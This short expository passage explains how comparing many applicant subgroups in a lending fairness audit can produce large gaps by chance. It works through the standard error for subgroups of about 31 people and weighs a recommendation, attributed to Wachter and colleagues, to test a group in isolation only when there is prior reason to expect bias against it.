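Comparing every subgroup can turn up large gaps that arise by chance. Five yes-or-no attributes divide 1,000 applicants into 32 subgroups of about 31 people each. If the lender approved half of all applicants at random, the difference between two such subgroups would have a standard error of about 0.13, so many pairs would differ by 0.20 or more. Wachter and colleagues recommend testing a group in isolation when there is convincing reason, before seeing the statistics, to expect bias against it, and using aggregate figures otherwise. This limits false alarms but could miss an unexpected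 gap like the one between younger and older women.
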